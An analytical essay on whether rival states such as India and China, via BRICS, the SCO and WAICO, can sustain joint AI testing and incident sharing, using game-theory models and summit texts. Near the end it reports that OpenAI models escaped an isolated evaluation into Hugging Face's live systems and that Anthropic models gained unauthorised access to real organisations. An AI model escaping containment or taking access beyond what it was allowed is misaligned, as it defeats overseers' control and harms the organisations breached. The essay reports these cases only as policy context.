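# Can small groups of rival states sustain cooperation on AI safety?

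## Rival states in small groups, and the safety work they might share

A government that wants help with a shared problem can take it to a body that almost every state belongs to, such as the United Nations, or to a minilateral group, a small set of states that cooperate on chosen subjects outside the universal bodies. According to the World Economic Forum's *What is 'minilateralism' and why is it on the rise?*, such groups put shared interests ahead of shared values or ideology, so governments with very different worldviews can still work together on a particular issue. The usual attraction is speed. I2U2, a partnership of India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States, held its first leaders' summit less than a year after it formed. The World Economic Forum also concedes that the commitments are voluntary, that nobody enforces them, and that a change of leader or a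 quarrel between two members can derail the work.

Some of these groups include strategic rivals, meaning states that expect to compete over security or power and plan for possible conflict with each other. India and China are the clearest case. Both belong to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and their soldiers killed one another on a disputed border in 2020. The question is whether such rivals could do technical work on AI safety together and sustain it for years. The work is fairly narrow and consists of testing AI models jointly and telling each other when an AI system has caused harm or nearly done so.

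*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) divides cooperation into coordination and collaboration. Coordination means that several parties state common views or goals and then pursue them separately. The paper's example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to steer AI towards good uses, without any joint effort to act on it. Collaboration means that the parties carry out one activity together, and the example is a joint testing exercise by the AI safety institutes of the United States and the United Kingdom. AI safety institutes are public or publicly backed bodies that test AI models and study their risks.

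Bucknall and colleagues admit that scholars do not agree on these terms. The distinction is still useful because the two things take such different amounts of effort. A minister can sign a statement in an afternoon, whereas a joint test takes staff, computers, an agreed method and some willingness to show the other side how one works. The American and British institutes belong to close allies, so their exercise illustrates collaboration but provides little evidence about whether rivals could manage it.

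### BRICS, the SCO and WAICO

BRICS began as an acronym that Jim O'Neill, then at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, coined in 2001 for the fast-growing economies of Brazil, Russia, India and China. The four countries held their first summit in June 2009 (Asialink, *The BRICS at 20*). South Africa joined in 2011, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the UAE in 2024, and Indonesia in January 2025. The group has almost no legal form. *BRICS Host Country*, a guide by Anantam IAS for candidates to the Indian civil service, describes it as having no charter or permanent secretariat, only annual summits, ministerial meetings and working groups. The chair rotates; India held it in 2026, and China hosts the next summit. The members disagree about what the group is for. According to Chatham House's *The India–China reset will continue at the BRICS summit* (2026), Brazil and India see it as a mainly economic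 project, while China and Russia see it as a geopolitical one.

Sources disagree on how many members BRICS has. The BRICS website of Brazil's 2025 presidency and New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, both list eleven, including Saudi Arabia. A column in the Deccan Chronicle (2026) counts ten and says Saudi Arabia never joined. *India's BRICS presidency faces serious challenges* (2026), in the Saudi newspaper Arab News, also leaves the kingdom off its list of new members. The sources differ because BRICS leaders decided in 2023 to admit Saudi Arabia, but the kingdom has not formally accepted. BRICS has no founding treaty, so there is no signature to settle whether Saudi Arabia is a member. This ambiguity does little harm at a summit, but a programme that circulates restricted test results or splits costs among its members would need a definite membership list.

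The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) has a firmer legal basis. China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan founded it in 2001, signed a charter in 2002 and gave it a permanent secretariat in Beijing. It deals with regional politics, economics and security. India and Pakistan joined together in 2017 because, according to the Deccan Chronicle, China had made India's entry conditional on Pakistan's. Their entry gave the SCO two pairs of nuclear-armed rivals, India with China and India with Pakistan. Iran joined in 2023 and Belarus in 2024. India's interest in the group has fluctuated. Chatham House points to the low-key virtual summit that New Delhi hosted in 2023 and to Prime Minister Narendra Modi's absence from the 2024 summit. At the 2026 summit in Bishkek, Modi signed a joint declaration with China's Xi Jinping and Russia's Vladimir Putin.

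The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the newest of the three and the only one dedicated to AI. China proposed it in July 2025, and representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, to promote international cooperation on AI and its global governance. Twelve of the first signatories were Asian states and ten were African, and Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia, Belarus and Russia also signed, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

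WAICO's day-to-day work is less clear. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work with one another and supporting open-source software. The objectives include promoting safe AI, but the listed functions include neither joint testing nor incident reporting. Hárs's *WAICO emerges* (2026) noted two days after the ceremony that the founding text was not yet public, so outsiders could not check the admission rules, structure or budget.

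With 29 signatories, WAICO was already at the limit of what "minilateral" can mean, and it has since grown to 38 founding members, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026* (2026). The World Economic Forum counts the G20 as minilateral, so a group of about twenty can still qualify. But WAICO, as Hárs points out, aims to be open to every state that accepts its principles, so it hopes to grow larger. It resembles a minilateral group mainly because it deals with a single subject and because the United States, the EU members and Japan did not sign.

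India did not sign either, so WAICO lacks the rivalry that most troubles BRICS and the SCO. It does include others, such as the one between China and Viet Nam, which both claim parts of the South China Sea. Viet Nam signed on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

### India and China since 2020

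India and China fought a war in 1962 and still dispute parts of their border. In 2020, a clash in the mountain region of Ladakh killed at least 20 Indian and four Chinese soldiers. A long standoff followed, with tens of thousands of troops on each side, backed by artillery, tanks and fighter jets (Associated Press, *India's Modi and China's Xi seek to reset ties on BRICS sidelines*, ABC News, 2026).

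The thaw began in 2024, when Modi and Xi met at the BRICS summit in Russia. They met again at an SCO summit in Tianjin in August 2025, and direct flights and border trade have since resumed. On 25 August 2026, Ajit Doval, India's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, held the 25th round of their boundary talks. The Pioneer's *Modi, Xi put border peace and trade concerns at centre* (2026) reports that the round produced an eight-point consensus on border management and further negotiations. On 12 September, Xi came to New Delhi for the BRICS summit, his first visit to India since 2019, and spoke with Modi for 50 minutes. Raj's *Xi’s India return signals thaw in ties* (2026) quotes the Indian foreign ministry's account: "Differences should not become disputes."

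All three leaders' meetings took place on the sidelines of a BRICS or SCO summit. Chatham House counts this ability to bring leaders together as BRICS's recent accomplishment. It is useful but modest compared with shared technical work, since the group provided the occasion and the two governments dealt only with each other.

Much of the quarrel remains. Trade between India and China came to $91.72 billion in the first half of 2026, and India's deficit was $67.1 billion, by The Pioneer's figures. India bought roughly $79 billion of goods from China and sold it about $12 billion. ABC News lists other sources of tension, including new military construction on both sides of the frontier, Beijing's unease at India's partnership with the United States, and restrictions on Chinese investment and technology. Those restrictions bear directly on AI, since a joint test might well involve running a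 Chinese model on Indian computers. A programme launched in 2026 would start in the best period the two countries have had since the clash, so a smooth first year would reveal little about how it would fare if relations worsened.

### Joint evaluations and incident reports

In a joint evaluation, bodies from two or more states test the same AI model with agreed methods and compare results. They give the model a fixed set of tasks, record what it does and score the answers by a rule chosen beforehand. They might check whether the model will explain how to make a nerve agent, and whether it still refuses a request in Hindi or Mandarin that it refused in English. Scores depend heavily on details such as the exact wording of a question, the number of attempts, and whether the model may search the web or run code. Two institutes that settle these details separately can get different scores for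 the same model just because their methods differ, so they need to agree on the details before a gap in scores becomes a finding worth explaining.

Open-weight models suit this work best. Anyone can download the trained parameters of such a model, so each side can run its own copy without needing the developer's permission or giving the rival access to its computers.

An incident report is one state's message to others about a harm or near miss involving an AI system. A useful report would identify the system and describe what it did, what damage it caused or nearly caused, and what investigators know about the cause and the remedy. Suppose fraudsters find a prompt that makes a popular model convincingly impersonate bank staff, and a bank notices before any money moves. A report would let regulators in other countries check whether the same prompt works against their own banks. Evaluators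 look for such faults in advance, while incident reports describe faults found in actual use, which evaluators can then include in later tests.

Rivals have a reason to share such things when the danger crosses borders. Bucknall and colleagues note that rivals sometimes cooperate on risks that no state can manage alone, citing agreements between the United States and China to combat money laundering through cryptocurrency. They expect the same reasoning to apply to AI, because a system developed in one country may cause harm in a rival country.

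Beijing presents China's low-cost open-source models as a public good, as TNW reports, and hopes other countries will adopt them. When an Indian company downloads one, it also gets any hidden flaws, and the developer cannot recall the copy. India therefore wants to hear about flaws early. China has an interest in hearing what goes wrong with its models in India, because the same models run at home and a criminal who learns to exploit one in Mumbai can use the same method against a victim in Shanghai.

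This gives both governments a reason to exchange warnings, but they still have reasons to withhold them. For instance, tests of whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons involve information that states guard closely. Bucknall and colleagues therefore assess four areas of safety research separately, based on what cooperation in each might reveal.

### What counts as delivery

Here, a programme that rivals set up together has "delivered" if it repeatedly produced the output it was set up to produce. It has "stalled" if the members agreed on it or launched it but no regular output followed. For joint evaluations, the output would be results on actual models, round after round. For incident sharing, it would be a continuing supply of reports that the recipients can use. A single successful pilot would be encouraging but would not count as delivering.

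A signed declaration does not count as delivery, because it records only an intention, and governments can sign the same text while still disagreeing about its subject. When Modi, Xi and Putin signed a declaration at Bishkek, India avoided endorsing the Belt and Road Initiative, the Chinese infrastructure programme that New Delhi has long opposed, as the Deccan Chronicle notes. Each government got wording it could accept, and the dispute remained unresolved. If signatures counted, nearly every summit would be a success, including those at which BRICS and the SCO have issued statements on AI. A declaration may still matter as the mandate officials need before they can begin, but delivery should then be measured by the work they went on to do.

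WAICO exists on paper but has no record of work to measure yet. It has a founding agreement and 38 founding members, and China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. Three days later, the Chinese spokesperson still described the organisation's physical operation as something China would work towards. On a strict reading of the yardstick, WAICO would count as stalled, but that would be harsh less than four months after the signing ceremony.

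## Why rivals cooperate at all, and what makes them stop

India and China have reasons to warn each other about dangerous AI systems and reasons to keep quiet. Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), a standard work on international institutions, argues that cooperation arises only in mixed situations like this one. In Keohane's sense, governments cooperate when their policies conflict or might conflict and they change them to suit each other better. This differs from harmony, where the policies already suit everyone and nobody needs to negotiate, and from discord, where the policies clash and nobody tries to adjust them. Rivalry therefore doesn't rule out joint testing, but whether joint testing works depends on what each side gains by keeping its word and by breaking it.

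### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Theorists usually study these incentives with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both cheat. Suppose India and China each test an AI model every year and promise to hand over their full results. A state cooperates if it hands them over and defects if it takes the other's results and holds back its own. The payoffs here are illustrative numbers, not measurements:

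- T = 5 for a state that withholds while the other shares (the temptation)
- R = 3 for each if both share (the reward)
- P = 1 for each if both withhold (the punishment)
- S = 0 for a state that shares and gets nothing back (the sucker's payoff)

If the two states meet only once, India does better by withholding whether China shares (5 instead of 3) or withholds (1 instead of 0). China faces the same payoffs, so both withhold and get 1, although both could have had 3 by sharing.

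Keohane explains that when states interact repeatedly, the losses from later retaliation can outweigh the short-run gain from cheating, provided that governments value the future enough and the injured side is willing to retaliate. He relies on the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who showed in the early 1980s how well a rule called tit for tat does in repeated games. A player who follows it cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. If both players follow it, they cooperate throughout.

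The payoffs determine how much states must value the future for sharing to be worthwhile. The discount factor d is the value today of one unit of payoff next year, so if d = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 now. Suppose both states follow the harshest rule and never share again once the other has withheld. If India always shares, it gets 3 every year, worth 3/(1−d) in total. If it withholds, it gets 5 once and 1 every year after that, worth 5 + d/(1−d). Sharing is at least as good as withholding when d is at least (T−R)/(T−P) = 2/4 = 0.5.

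A political event such as a border clash could also end the programme, even if neither side cheated. If this happens with probability q each year, next year's exchange takes place with probability 1−q, so the effective discount factor falls from d to d(1−q). With d = 0.9, sharing is still worthwhile as long as 0.9(1−q) is at least 0.5, so q can be as high as about 44%.

That looks very tolerant, but it only covers whether the two states would keep their word while the programme lasts. With a 44% risk of ending each year, the programme has about a 5% chance of lasting five years.

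If states retaliate more gently, using tit for tat, they must also be more patient for cooperation to last. A state could cheat every second year, collecting 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. Deterring this requires an effective discount factor of at least two-thirds, which lowers the highest tolerable q to about 26%.

### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

The analysis so far assumes that India cares only about its own payoff. Realists, who explain world politics by power and insecurity, think this leaves out the main obstacle to cooperation. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco argued that theorists of institutions had misunderstood how anarchy, the lack of any government above states, discourages cooperation. He thought they had neglected relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival. Keohane had noted that governments may resist a deal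 that benefits everyone if it helps others more, but the core of his theory assumes that governments care only about their own payoffs.

The model can include this worry if each state subtracts a share r of its rival's payoff from its own. Mutual sharing is then worth 3−3r to India, and mutual withholding is worth 1−r. Withholding while China shares is still worth 5, because China gets 0. With these values, the earlier formula gives a new threshold of (2+3r)/(4+r).

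At r = 0.5, where India would give up half a point to deny China one, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.78, and the political risk that cooperation can withstand falls from 44% a year to about 14%. At r = 1, mutual sharing and mutual withholding are both worth zero, so the two sides gain nothing by cooperating. The threshold is then 1, which no government that discounts the future at all can meet. The r = 1 result holds for any payoffs, as long as both sides get the same from sharing. Keohane's example uses payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, which give a threshold of 0.5 at r = 0 and 0.8 at r = 0.5, so the choice of payoffs matters little here.

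How the gains are split matters more. Suppose that China, with its larger AI industry, gets 4 instead of 3 from mutual sharing, while India still gets 3. If r is zero, India's calculation doesn't change. But at r = 0.5, India subtracts half of China's gain and values mutual sharing at only 3 − 2 = 1. Its threshold rises to about 0.89, and the yearly risk it can bear falls from 14% to about 1%.

The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) rejects the contrast between absolute and relative gains because dividing a good is always relative. Its example is the 1993 border agreement between India and China, which reaffirmed a status quo that China had largely imposed after the 1962 war. India got less than it wanted, and the goodwill that followed did not change the division. The argument is hard to dispute for land, but two governments can hold the same test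 results at once. A joint programme would still have to settle whose methods become the standard and which country hosts the staff, and an Indian negotiator would probably look for losses there. But India did sign in 1993, so a relative loss does not always prevent agreement if the alternative looks worse.

### What the model leaves out

Permanent retaliation depends on each state being able to see what the other did. That is doubtful in a joint evaluation, because honest differences in method can produce score gaps that look like doctored data. If there is a 5% chance each year that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated, there is about a 40% chance that permanent retaliation will end the programme within ten years, even if nobody cheats. Tit for tat lets cooperation resume, but one mistaken reprisal can still set off a series of others.

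Keohane proposes institutions as a remedy for bad information. He borrows from the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one offer a low price, owners of good cars refuse to sell, and trades that would have suited both sides never happen. A government that suspects its partner is withholding information will likewise turn down a fair deal. Institutions help by giving members more equal information and by setting rules once, so officials don't have to renegotiate them for every case.

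They matter for another reason when harm crosses borders. Keohane observes that sovereignty in effect leaves the victims to bear the harm. If a flawed Chinese model harms people in India, India has no court that can make China pay. The economist Ronald Coase showed that two sides in such a dispute can still bargain their way to an efficient outcome if legal liability is clear, information is perfect and bargaining is costless. In Keohane's example, soot from a paint factory dirties the clothes that a laundry hangs out to dry. Moving the drying indoors would cost the laundry $20,000, but the factory could stop the soot for $10,000, so both gain if the laundry pays the factory an amount in between. Similarly, India might offer China something in return for early warnings. But world politics meets none of Coase's three conditions.

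Keohane also argues that institutions are easier to maintain than to create. A testing programme might survive in conditions under which nobody would have founded it, which is an argument for starting one during the present thaw between India and China. The hard part is agreeing on terms. Fearon points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that a long future helps to sustain a deal but may also delay it, because governments that expect to live with the terms for decades have more reason to hold out for better ones.

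The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, but a deal that benefits one ministry often hurts another. Keohane argues that when a government trades a concession on one issue for a favour on another, the department that loses by the trade will seldom accept it willingly. India's technology ministry might want Chinese test data while its security officials want fewer Chinese systems in the country, and we can't predict from the payoffs above who would prevail.

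### How many members?

Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) names three things that governments can change to make cooperation easier: the payoffs, the weight of the future and the number of players. The case for small numbers is fairly recent. *New Multilateralism* (2021) credits the political economist Miles Kahler with coining "minilateralism" in 1992 and the journalist Moisés Naím with popularising it. In *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (1992), Kahler described postwar multilateralism as governance of the "many", with terms of entry that weaker and poorer states could hope to meet, whereas minilateralism meant governance by great powers working together.

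In *Minilateralism* (2009), Naím advised governments to bring together the smallest number of countries that can have the largest effect on a problem, which he called the "magic number". It was about 20 for climate change, because the top 20 polluters produced 75% of greenhouse gas emissions, and 21 for nuclear proliferation. By this test, the right group for AI safety depends on the task. BRICS can't be the right group for advanced AI as a whole because it leaves out the United States. But China and India might be enough to address flaws in Chinese open-weight models that Indian companies use.

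Falkner (2015), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*, accepts that small groups bargain more easily. They have fewer interests to reconcile and fewer side deals to strike, and negotiators meeting in private have less reason to posture. At the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, two weeks of talks among all the parties failed, and then a handful of leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, agreed on a short text. But Falkner argues that they managed this because they left out the hardest question, how to divide the burden of cutting emissions. Negotiating in a smaller group did not make reluctant governments more willing to take on that burden.

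Falkner contrasts this with GATT, the trade agreement that began with 23 countries in the 1940s. Its members all gained from lower tariffs and could deny those gains to outsiders. Safety research can also reward joining if test results circulate only among members, but published results help even governments that contributed nothing.

Adding members also adds relationships that can go wrong. Abhinandan Kumar, writing for the Lowy Institute in 2026, notes that four states have six bilateral relationships among them. A group of n states has n(n−1)/2, so eleven states have 55 and the 29 that first signed up to WAICO have 406. This growth is quadratic, not "exponential" as Kumar says, but a dispute between just two members can be enough to cause trouble. Kumar reports that a meeting of BRICS foreign ministers in New Delhi ended without a joint statement, mainly because Iran and the UAE disagreed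 over the conflict in West Asia.

The political scientist Duncan Snidal found that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. If only two states exist, any ground one gains on the other is the other's loss. But when there are many, two states that cooperate both gain on those that don't, which makes up for a slightly uneven split of the benefits between them.

The result is still in dispute. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal replied with another proof that did not need those assumptions (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993). *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (Mosher 2003) argues that this line of analysis rests on two inaccurate assumptions. A research project listed by CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research, holds that the result fails for public goods, which nobody can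 be kept from enjoying, but it cites only a master's dissertation for this claim. Published safety findings would be public goods in this sense.

The illustrative model can show both effects together. Suppose India compares its gain with the average gain of all the other members, so that at r = 0.5 China's payoff gets a weight of only 0.5/(n−1). This roughly follows Snidal's idea but is not his model. Also suppose that each pair of members has an independent 1% chance each year of a quarrel that ends the programme, and that d is still 0.9.

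| Members | Pairs | Yearly chance that a quarrel ends the programme | Highest yearly chance at which sharing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1% | 14% |
| 4 | 6 | 6% | 33% |
| 11 | 55 | 42% | 41% |
| 29 | 406 | 98% | 43% |

As a group grows from two members to four, Snidal's effect is much stronger than the effect of adding pairs that could quarrel. By eleven members the two effects are about equal. Beyond that, the added pairs matter far more, because the tolerable risk never exceeds 44% while the chance of a quarrel keeps climbing towards certainty. The 1% figure is invented, so the exact crossing point means little.

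One assumption is that India watches every member equally, but it watches China far more closely than it watches Brazil. If all its concern stays on China, the last column remains at 14% whatever the size of the group, and six members are already too many. Another assumption is that any quarrel stops the whole programme. The risk would be much lower if the group's rules let the remaining members carry on without the quarrelling pair.

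### High compliance and shallow promises

A programme can appear successful because its members promised very little. In the early 1990s a group of scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, found that states mostly comply with their treaties and that punishment does little to explain why. They attributed most failures to vague wording, weak administration or unexpected social and economic change, and they recommended consultation, technical help and openness over sanctions. If they are right, groups such as BRICS could sustain cooperation even though they have few means of punishing anyone.

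Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties but doubt that this shows much cooperation. They imagine a school board member who hears as few wrong notes from her district's orchestras, whose rehearsals were cut, as from those in a rival district that kept its funding. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may now be playing easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and seldom spend years negotiating promises they expect to break, so they may comply because the treaties require little. Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

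The more an agreement requires states to change their behavior, the more a state can gain by cheating. In one model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and value a payoff in the next period at 95% of the same payoff now. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

The Cold War SALT agreements required little restraint from either side. The interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers when the United States had none under construction, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it was building. SALT II left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious and had the worst compliance problems. Japan broke its rules systematically and often in secret.

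Downs and colleagues admit that some evidence counts against their argument. The START agreement cut the warheads it covered by 40% without enforcement provisions. They hesitate to call it a deep agreement because the Soviet system that built the missiles had collapsed, and Moscow might have made the cuts anyway. The doubt is fair, but it shows how much their measure of depth depends on guessing what would have happened without the agreement.

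Work on AI requires the same guess. If India and China agreed to swap test scores that both had already published, they could comply perfectly for decades and learn nothing. Joint tests of open-weight models would go somewhat deeper, because each side could run tests alone but would not share a method or compare results without the agreement. Handing over unpublished findings about a dangerous flaw in one's own leading model would be deeper still, and the temptation to hold back would be greatest there. The main penalty available would be to stop sharing in return, as in the theoretical model. Any count of how often BRICS members keep their summit promises also has to allow for how hard those promises were to keep.

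## How BRICS, the SCO and WAICO reach decisions on AI

At the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, Modi proposed global standards for verifying digital content, so that people could tell where a picture or video came from. He called the leaders' joint statement on AI, released at the same summit, "a positive step in this direction", according to PMIndia's *PM's statement during the BRICS session*. The joint statement has one paragraph on fake text, images and video and another on technical standards, but no standard for checking where content comes from. Negotiators had already finished the text when Modi spoke, so his speech could not change it.

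The main negotiators are the sherpas, officials whom the leaders appoint as their personal representatives. Ministries and working groups propose wording in their own fields, the country in the chair writes a draft, and the sherpas bargain over it until no government objects. The leaders then adopt it, so a leader's speech at the summit matters mostly for the next round of negotiations. A proposal can be dropped at any stage, and the public rarely learns who dropped it.

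The BRICS Think Tanks Council's *Summit Declarations* describes a summit's declaration as a formal, consensus-based document. Under the consensus rule, a decision passes only if no member objects, so a government that dislikes a proposal but can accept it only has to stay silent. India and China can each block the other's AI proposals from becoming BRICS policy. This veto makes it safer for rivals to belong to the same group, but it also pushes negotiators towards wording that requires little of any member.

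The BRICS chair, which changes every year and passes to China in 2027, chooses the year's theme, calls the meetings and writes the first drafts. D’Auria, in *BRICS Summit signs historic commitment in Rio*, counts 126 commitments in the Rio declaration, which followed more than 200 meetings. India's year as chair included over 400 meetings and other events in 30 cities, according to the leaders' New Delhi Declaration, which appears in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026).

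BRICS meets often, but it has no secretariat to keep track of those 126 commitments after the chair changes. Its one large permanent institution, the New Development Bank, is a lender with its own treaty and staff. Follow-up on AI depends on the member governments and on whether the next chair cares about the subject. If each incoming chair had an 80% chance of keeping a testing project on the agenda, the project would have about a 41% chance of surviving four handovers, even if the members never quarrelled. The 80% is invented, but any programme that needs renewed support every January faces this kind of attrition.

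### The Rio statement

In *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance*, written for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Sun (2025) presented the statement as the first text on AI governance that BRICS leaders had agreed by consensus. D'Auria reports that Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba, which are partner countries rather than full members, also endorsed it. The leaders describe its contents as guidelines and limit them to non-military uses of AI.

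Most of the text is about development, including access to technology, data, intellectual property, jobs, schools and the environment. In the one short paragraph on safety, the leaders acknowledge the need for safe and trustworthy AI, reaffirm the importance of working together to protect against malicious uses, and ask for systems that make it easier to detect and prevent fraud, cyberattacks and similar misuse.

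Some phrases in the guidelines could help an official seeking permission to start joint testing. The leaders want "independent audit mechanisms" to guard against bias, and they encourage open-source development partly so that outside researchers can scrutinise AI systems. They also want tools that quickly flag disinformation, which is the closest the text comes to incident sharing. But they don't commit any government to test a model, report an incident, pay for anything or meet a deadline, and they don't assign any ministry or working group to carry out the guidelines.

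A separate paragraph deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. The leaders ask for a prudent approach and warn that a few actors could control AGI, which would widen inequality and make other countries dependent on those actors. They mention human oversight in a paragraph on the public interest, but they don't discuss how to check whether a powerful system is still under control.

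The consensus rule's effect shows in the text's qualifiers. Countries are to address AI risks "in accordance with national policies and security considerations", and similar phrases about national laws, policies or priorities appear in three other paragraphs. A government could cite the security phrase to refuse to share test results without breaking its word. By the standard that Downs and colleagues apply to treaties, the agreement is very shallow, because a member could comply without changing anything it does.

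The leaders also put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and wrote that fragmentation and duplication "must be avoided at all costs". A government that disliked a BRICS testing programme could quote that line against it. Supporters could reply that the leaders recognised a complementary role for regional frameworks in the same paragraph. The supporters would probably have the stronger argument, because no UN body would be running the same tests, but under consensus even a weak objection can block a proposal.

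BRICS governments have repeatedly endorsed the statement in official documents. The leaders' main declaration at Rio stressed its importance. In September 2025, BRICS ministers reaffirmed their commitment to implementing it, and the document from the foreign ministers' meeting in May 2026 backed implementation again, according to NDTV (2026). It is hard to know what these promises involve. The statement assigns no tasks, so nobody can show that a government has failed to implement it.

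### From the failed joint statement to the New Delhi Declaration

The BRICS foreign ministers met in New Delhi on 14 and 15 May 2026, four months before the leaders' summit. They had a long text covering AI, climate finance, terrorism, trade and other subjects, but could not issue it jointly because Iran and the UAE disagreed over the war in West Asia. India published it instead as a "Chair's Statement and Outcome Document". Defence24's *BRICS summit reveals fault lines over Middle East* (2026) reports that the ministers produced no joint declaration and that India's document acknowledged differences among "some members".

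TV BRICS's *BRICS Ministers of Foreign Affairs adopt joint statement* (2026) describes the same 63-point document as a joint statement, but the document's own title suggests otherwise. In a joint statement every government agrees to the wording, whereas in a chair's statement the host reports the members' positions. Neither is legally binding, so the label makes little difference to a paragraph of principles. It would matter more to a testing programme, because an official who wants to send engineers abroad or release data to a rival needs to cite something their own government has agreed to.

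No member seems to have objected to the passage on AI. According to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026), the passage presented AI as a major opportunity for growth and sustainable development and stressed cooperation to make AI resources more accessible. It lost its joint status because the same document also covered West Asia. Suppose an AI text has a 90% chance of being accepted by every member on its own, and a text on West Asia has a 50% chance. A single document containing both would have a 45% chance if the objections are unrelated.

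At Rio, BRICS leaders issued their AI statement separately from the main declaration. A testing programme could also have its own document, which would protect it from disputes over an unrelated war, but not from a government that blocks unrelated business to put pressure on a rival.

The damage in May was also temporary. On 12 September the leaders adopted a joint declaration whose language on AI was close to that of the May document. Zhang (2026), in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives AI one sentence, in which the leaders recognise its "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development. MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, an opinion piece in The Pioneer, reports that the leaders also called for access, safety, security and international cooperation,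 particularly for the Global South, and promised digital skills and a workforce prepared for the future. Neither Zhang nor MK mentions joint tests, incident reports, money for AI safety or a deadline.

MK complains that the leaders treated safety as one desirable goal among many and did nothing to restrain the most powerful models. The timing gives the complaint some force, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped from an isolated evaluation and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three cases in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations.

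BRICS has no American member, so it could not have slowed those two companies. But its members could have agreed to tell each other if a model escaped from a test in one of their laboratories. That would have been a fairly small commitment, and few summits will have such a recent example to support it. MK wants India to go further and open talks with the United States, China and other leading AI states on a temporary slowdown, with independent evaluators inside the companies.

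### Xi's offer and India's reasons for caution

Xi made a more concrete offer in New Delhi. MK reports that he proposed BRICS cooperation on open-source AI and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, including an open-source AI community, shared models, training and a cloud platform. As chair in 2027, China can put these ideas on the agenda at successive meetings, but it will still need India not to object. Zhang's Xinhua report on the declaration doesn't mention the other leaders endorsing Xi's offer. Xinhua would have had good reason to include an endorsement, but the report is short and may have left it out.

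The offer makes most sense for poorer states. A government that can't afford to train a leading model can download one, adapt it to local languages and run it without a foreign company's permission. Every BRICS leader, including Modi, had already encouraged open-source development at Rio. A country that turns down Chinese technology may come to depend on American technology, which also comes with conditions.

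Jiang (2026), in *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, gives an example from the UAE. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Emirati AI company, and the Biden administration required G42 to remove equipment from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. In January 2025 Washington issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers of access to AI technology. China, Russia and Iran were in the most restricted tier, and virtually all the other BRICS members faced specific limits. Washington revoked the rule that May. After seeing this, a government might well want an AI model that no foreign government can take away.

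India also has good reason to be cautious. Jiang groups it with Saudi Arabia and the UAE as members that depend heavily on Western technology and try to limit the risks. India encourages Amazon, Microsoft and Google to build data centres there in return for research cooperation and training, and its data protection law requires sensitive sectors to keep data in the country. Using a Chinese cloud platform would make India dependent on China as well, a state with which it has an unsettled border. In a crisis, China could order the operator to cut off the service or hand over the data stored on it, and even a threat to do so might limit what India felt free to do.

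Parts of Jiang's report would make an Indian official more wary. Jiang recommends using the Belt and Road Initiative to fill gaps in AI infrastructure across BRICS, and drawing on China's technical strengths to write common rules for auditing algorithms. India has long opposed the Belt and Road Initiative. The auditing rules would give China a relative gain, since Chinese companies would already know the methods that everyone else had to learn. These recommendations come from a university team, not the Chinese government, but Indian negotiators will probably expect Beijing to want something similar.

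The objections to the cloud platform are much stronger than those to the rest of the offer. Whoever runs a cloud platform controls the machines that process its users' data. A downloaded model can run on an Indian computer with no connection to China, so the developer can't see the data or withdraw the copy. The model may still have hidden flaws or avoid subjects that Beijing dislikes, but Indian testers can look for both. Training people is less risky still, although teachers tend to pass on their own methods. India could accept the shared models and refuse the cloud platform, unless China insisted on a single package.

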